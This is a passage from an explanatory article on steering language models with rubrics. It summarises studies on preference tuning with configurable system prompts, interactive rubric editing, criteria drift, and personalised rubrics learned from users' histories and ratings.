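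The readers had no part in the process, but Ueda and Takayanagi propose letting them choose or adjust the criteria in future work. Each round of revision on a longer story added about 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, on top of the other overhead of writing a rubric at the moment of use.

### A policy trained to obey stated criteria

Gallego's main method, Configurable Preference Tuning, trains a model to change its style when its system prompt changes. It uses rubrics to make the training data:

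1. A strong "teacher" model writes two responses to the same prompt $x$, aiming for different scores on one rubric. Call them $y_1$ and $y_2$.
2. The teacher summarizes each target as a system prompt of two or three sentences. For a rubric about unconventional writing, $s_1$ might call for fragmented, illogical text and $s_2$ for clear, conventional text.
3. The training data include the pair twice. With $s_1$, the preferred response is $y_1$. With $s_2$, it is $y_2$.
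4. DPO trains a smaller model on these preferences.

Using the same pair in both directions forces the model to pay attention to the system prompt. Let $m(s)$ be the DPO margin, which measures how far training has moved the policy toward $y_1$ and away from $y_2$ when the system prompt is $s$. The loss for the two examples is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m(s_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-m(s_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the policy ignores the system prompt, both margins equal the same number $m$, and the loss is lowest at $m=0$. That lowest value, $2\log 2$ or about 1.39, is also the loss before training, so general changes in style can't reduce it. A policy that responds to the system prompt can have margins of 2 and −2, which lower the loss to about 0.25.

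The dataset had 900 examples, based on four rubrics with three target levels each. Gallego trained five models on it and tested them with system prompts for every combination of rubric and level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the responses against the full rubrics. Accuracy is the share of responses whose score fell in the intended range: up to 40 for low, 40 to 92.5 for moderate, and above 92.5 for extremely high. The rank correlation measures whether higher targets led to higher scores.

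| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Rocinante-12B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Training made every model more accurate, but the untrained models already followed the same system prompts fairly well. Phi-4-14B's rank correlation hardly changed, so it could already adjust its output in the right direction before training and mostly learned how much to adjust it.

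This method comes closer to a permanent setting than the other ways to turn criteria into controls, because a model trained on a style can apply it to any writing task. Its reliance on trained styles is also a limitation, since the tests seem to have used the same four rubrics as the training and so don't show whether the model would follow a new criterion. Almost every prompt-specific criterion, such as "Includes rest breaks", would be new. Gallego also leaves combining several attributes to future work, but even a short rubric has several criteria that the answer must meet together.

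### What happened when people used and edited rubrics

In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) studied how people work with rubrics. In their system, GPT-4.1 scores a piece of writing on each criterion. Users can click on a score to see why the text received it, or on a higher score to see why the text fell short. Another button suggests edits to reach the higher score, and users can accept or reject each one.

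In one experiment, 48 people revised argumentative essays that had scored about 60 out of 100. In another, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch for advertisements and student speeches, and their feedback was based on a rubric for judging rubrics. Each experiment compared three groups. The first got an overall score and a general comment, the second saw scores on a read-only rubric, and the third used an interactive rubric. The first two groups could ask a chatbot for revisions.

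| Measure | General comment | Read-only rubric | Interactive rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay improvement, general judge | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Essay improvement, rubric-based judge | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Quality of new rubrics, rubric-based judge | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Helpfulness when revising (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness when writing rubrics (−3 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

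The interactive rubric improved essays by 7 to 7.5 points more than the read-only one, though the difference was statistically significant only under the general judge. Its new rubrics scored 6.6 points higher, also a significant difference. Being able to read the criteria helped less reliably. People who wrote rubrics found read-only scores less helpful than a general comment, perhaps because a low score without an explanation is frustrating.

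GPT-4.1 may have contributed much of the essay improvement, since participants could get a set of edits with one click. But the participants seem to have learned something too, based on essays they revised without AI help before and after using the system. In the interactive group, these revisions gained 9.7 points more after using the system than before, compared with 6.3 in the read-only group and 4.2 in the group with general comments. The scores are fairly trustworthy, because two experienced writing tutors graded half of the essays and their total scores agreed closely with the rubric-based judge's (a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

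Bai and colleagues describe their system as more controllable than the alternatives, and it helped people produce better work. But participants' ratings of their own control, the result that bears most directly on steering, didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

Six other people used the whole system. They wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and went back to change the rubric when they disagreed with the result. One noticed that a criterion called "organization" was also leading the model to correct grammar, and wanted to narrow it to structure. This is steering in the full sense, because the user traced an unwanted effect to a criterion they could change. Participants went back to the rubric 1.9 times on average. Between the first and last versions, the scores of their rubrics rose by 7.5 points and those of their texts by 10.5, but without a comparison group, it is unclear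 how much of this came from editing the rubric.

They also found it tiring. One said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt "like my brain was splitting in two", and another disliked switching between the roles of teacher and editor. In the larger experiments, one person didn't know which of the many criteria to work on, and others complained that the suggested revisions kept getting longer. A user who only wants a walking tour probably won't do this much work, though someone who plans tours for a living might.

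In these experiments, participants edited a rubric in GPT-4.1's prompt, and their edits were unrelated to how developers had trained the model. Gallego trained models to follow rubrics but did not test them with users. Neither study shows what happens when users edit the criteria of a rubric-trained model. An experiment on that question would also need a comparison group that types follow-up requests instead, since users can already do that.

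### People change their criteria when they see the output

Criteria written before a model answers are useful for steering it only if users already know what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) suggests that they often don't. It describes EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria for checking a model's outputs, turns them into programs or prompts for a judge, and keeps the versions that best match the user's grades. Nine developers with experience of language models used it to check how well GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets.

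Eight of the nine users were pleasantly surprised by how closely the tool's suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the tool cured writer's block. This supports the idea that a model can help users by proposing criteria they would recognize as what they want but might not have written themselves.

But the criteria changed. Five developers wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs vary, they wanted to require only that most of it be. Another developer had to reconsider whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained it only as a hashtag, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call this criteria drift, and point out that teachers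 also revise their rubrics as they grade.

Some of this drift comes from developers learning what they want, as when they notice an unexpected mistake. Some may come from developers lowering their standards to fit what the model can do. A developer who relaxes "all" to "most" might be doing either, since the original rule may have been too strict, and the study can't separate the two. The study was also small, and its sessions lasted at most about 40 minutes. The criteria might have settled with more time, but the researchers doubt it because the changes depended on the outputs, and a new model would produce new ones.

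Drift is a problem for any rubric written before its author has seen a response, including the human-written rubrics in RubricBench. Explicit conditions such as a word limit should be fairly stable, but criteria that depend on taste or on unfamiliar mistakes are more likely to change. Adding criteria during training addresses part of the problem, but a model identifies the missing criteria without input from the person who will use the answer.

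The practical solution is to show users the criteria together with a first draft. Someone planning the tour might agree that it should include rest breaks, then see that every break is in a bar and realize they wanted benches near public toilets. They can still change the criterion before the final answer is written. This favors revision over the other methods, although a user can also edit criteria in the prompt and ask for a new response.

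### Rubrics learned from one person's history

Criteria specific to a user are narrower than general ones such as brevity or accuracy, but they carry over to the user's next prompt, unlike prompt-specific criteria such as rest breaks.

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to propose criteria from samples of a user's writing. The system then checks each criterion against all the samples and keeps it only if a set share of them meet it (as high as 100%). "Includes rest breaks" would fail this test, while "uses short paragraphs" might pass.

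A criterion that almost any text meets, such as "is written in clear English", would pass as well. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards the rubric generator for telling the user's real writing from good imitations by other models. The main part of the reward is

$$\Gamma = \prod_{y'} \sigma\big(\kappa\,(S(y) - S(y'))\big)$$

where $S$ is a text's score on the rubric, $y$ is the user's text, each $y'$ is an imitation, and $\kappa$ controls how much a gap in scores counts. With two imitations, a rubric that all three texts meet equally gives $\Gamma = 0.25$. If the user's text meets every criterion and each imitation meets half, $\Gamma$ is about 0.99 for $\kappa = 10$. Qiu and colleagues built this to evaluate personalized models, so a user could steer with the criteria only after putting them in a prompt or a revision loop. The criteria also describe how the person writes, which may not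 be what they want to read. Someone who writes short, blunt emails may still want a detailed tour plan.

Ratings avoid this problem, but they take effort to collect. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers chat with role-playing characters and rate their satisfaction at each turn, for about 1,000 ratings per person. A model then wrote a rubric for each volunteer from some of their rated conversations. On conversations the model hadn't seen, the personal rubrics agreed better with the volunteers' ratings than a general rubric did. This shows that a fixed personal rubric can predict satisfaction, at least for people who supply that much data.

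PREFINE used much less history and still produced stories that people preferred. Fourteen graduate students rated some stories and explained their ratings, and the system wrote a rubric for each student. Each student then ranked three stories for each of four premises. The PREFINE stories had an average rank of 1.35, compared with 1.98 for stories revised with a fixed rubric and 2.67 for stories written with the history in the prompt. Students who thought their rubric suited them also tended to rate the stories made with it higher, although some may just have rated everything generously.

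A system can also learn about a person while keeping the axes the same for everyone. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, train a separate model for each of 16 to 29 fixed reward dimensions and blend the models using weights that suit the user. They argue that people may find it easier to choose between two outputs than to set numerical weights, so they infer the weights $w$ from such choices. The probability that the user prefers output A to output B is

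$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d$ lists how much better A is than B on each dimension, and $\tau$ is smaller for a more consistent user. Suppose the dimensions are brevity and vividness, the user weights them 0.7 and 0.3, and A is better by 1 on brevity but worse by 0.5 on vividness. With $\tau = 0.5$, the user prefers A about 75% of the time. The system works backwards from many such choices to the likely weights.

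After making 100 choices, simulated users preferred their personal blend to an equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. This control carries over well because the weights apply to every prompt for the task, and it is easy to judge because the user only has to compare outputs. But users can't request rest breaks by changing the weights unless one of the dimensions covers them.

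Han and colleagues found that the value of personal criteria depends on the person. Their method trains a model to keep notes about a user across many conversations so that it can later tailor its answers to that user. One set of criteria for good notes applies to everyone, and each user also gets criteria based on the mistakes the model made with that user. For example, for a user whose tastes changed often, the system learned to treat any preference older than two conversations as out of date. The criteria affect only how much credit each word of a successful set of notes receives in GRPO.

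On the shorter version of the main test, the model scored 76.8% with both sets of criteria, 70.3% with only the shared ones and 66.5% with only the personal ones. When at least 40% of users needed the same personal criterion, the system moved it to the shared set. Without this step, the score fell to 54.1%. Many criteria that looked personal were therefore probably useful to other people too.

The personal criteria helped users with stable preferences most. Han and colleagues suggest that the shared criteria already covered the typical problem with changeable users, relying on outdated preferences, while stable users had more individual problems. For changeable users who also interacted often, adding personal criteria lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, possibly because their preferences changed before the system had enough evidence to learn them. All 20 users were simulated, so real people may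 not divide this way. If they do, those with the most changeable preferences would have the most reason to correct their criteria by hand, but they couldn't do so here because the finished model no longer uses the criteria.
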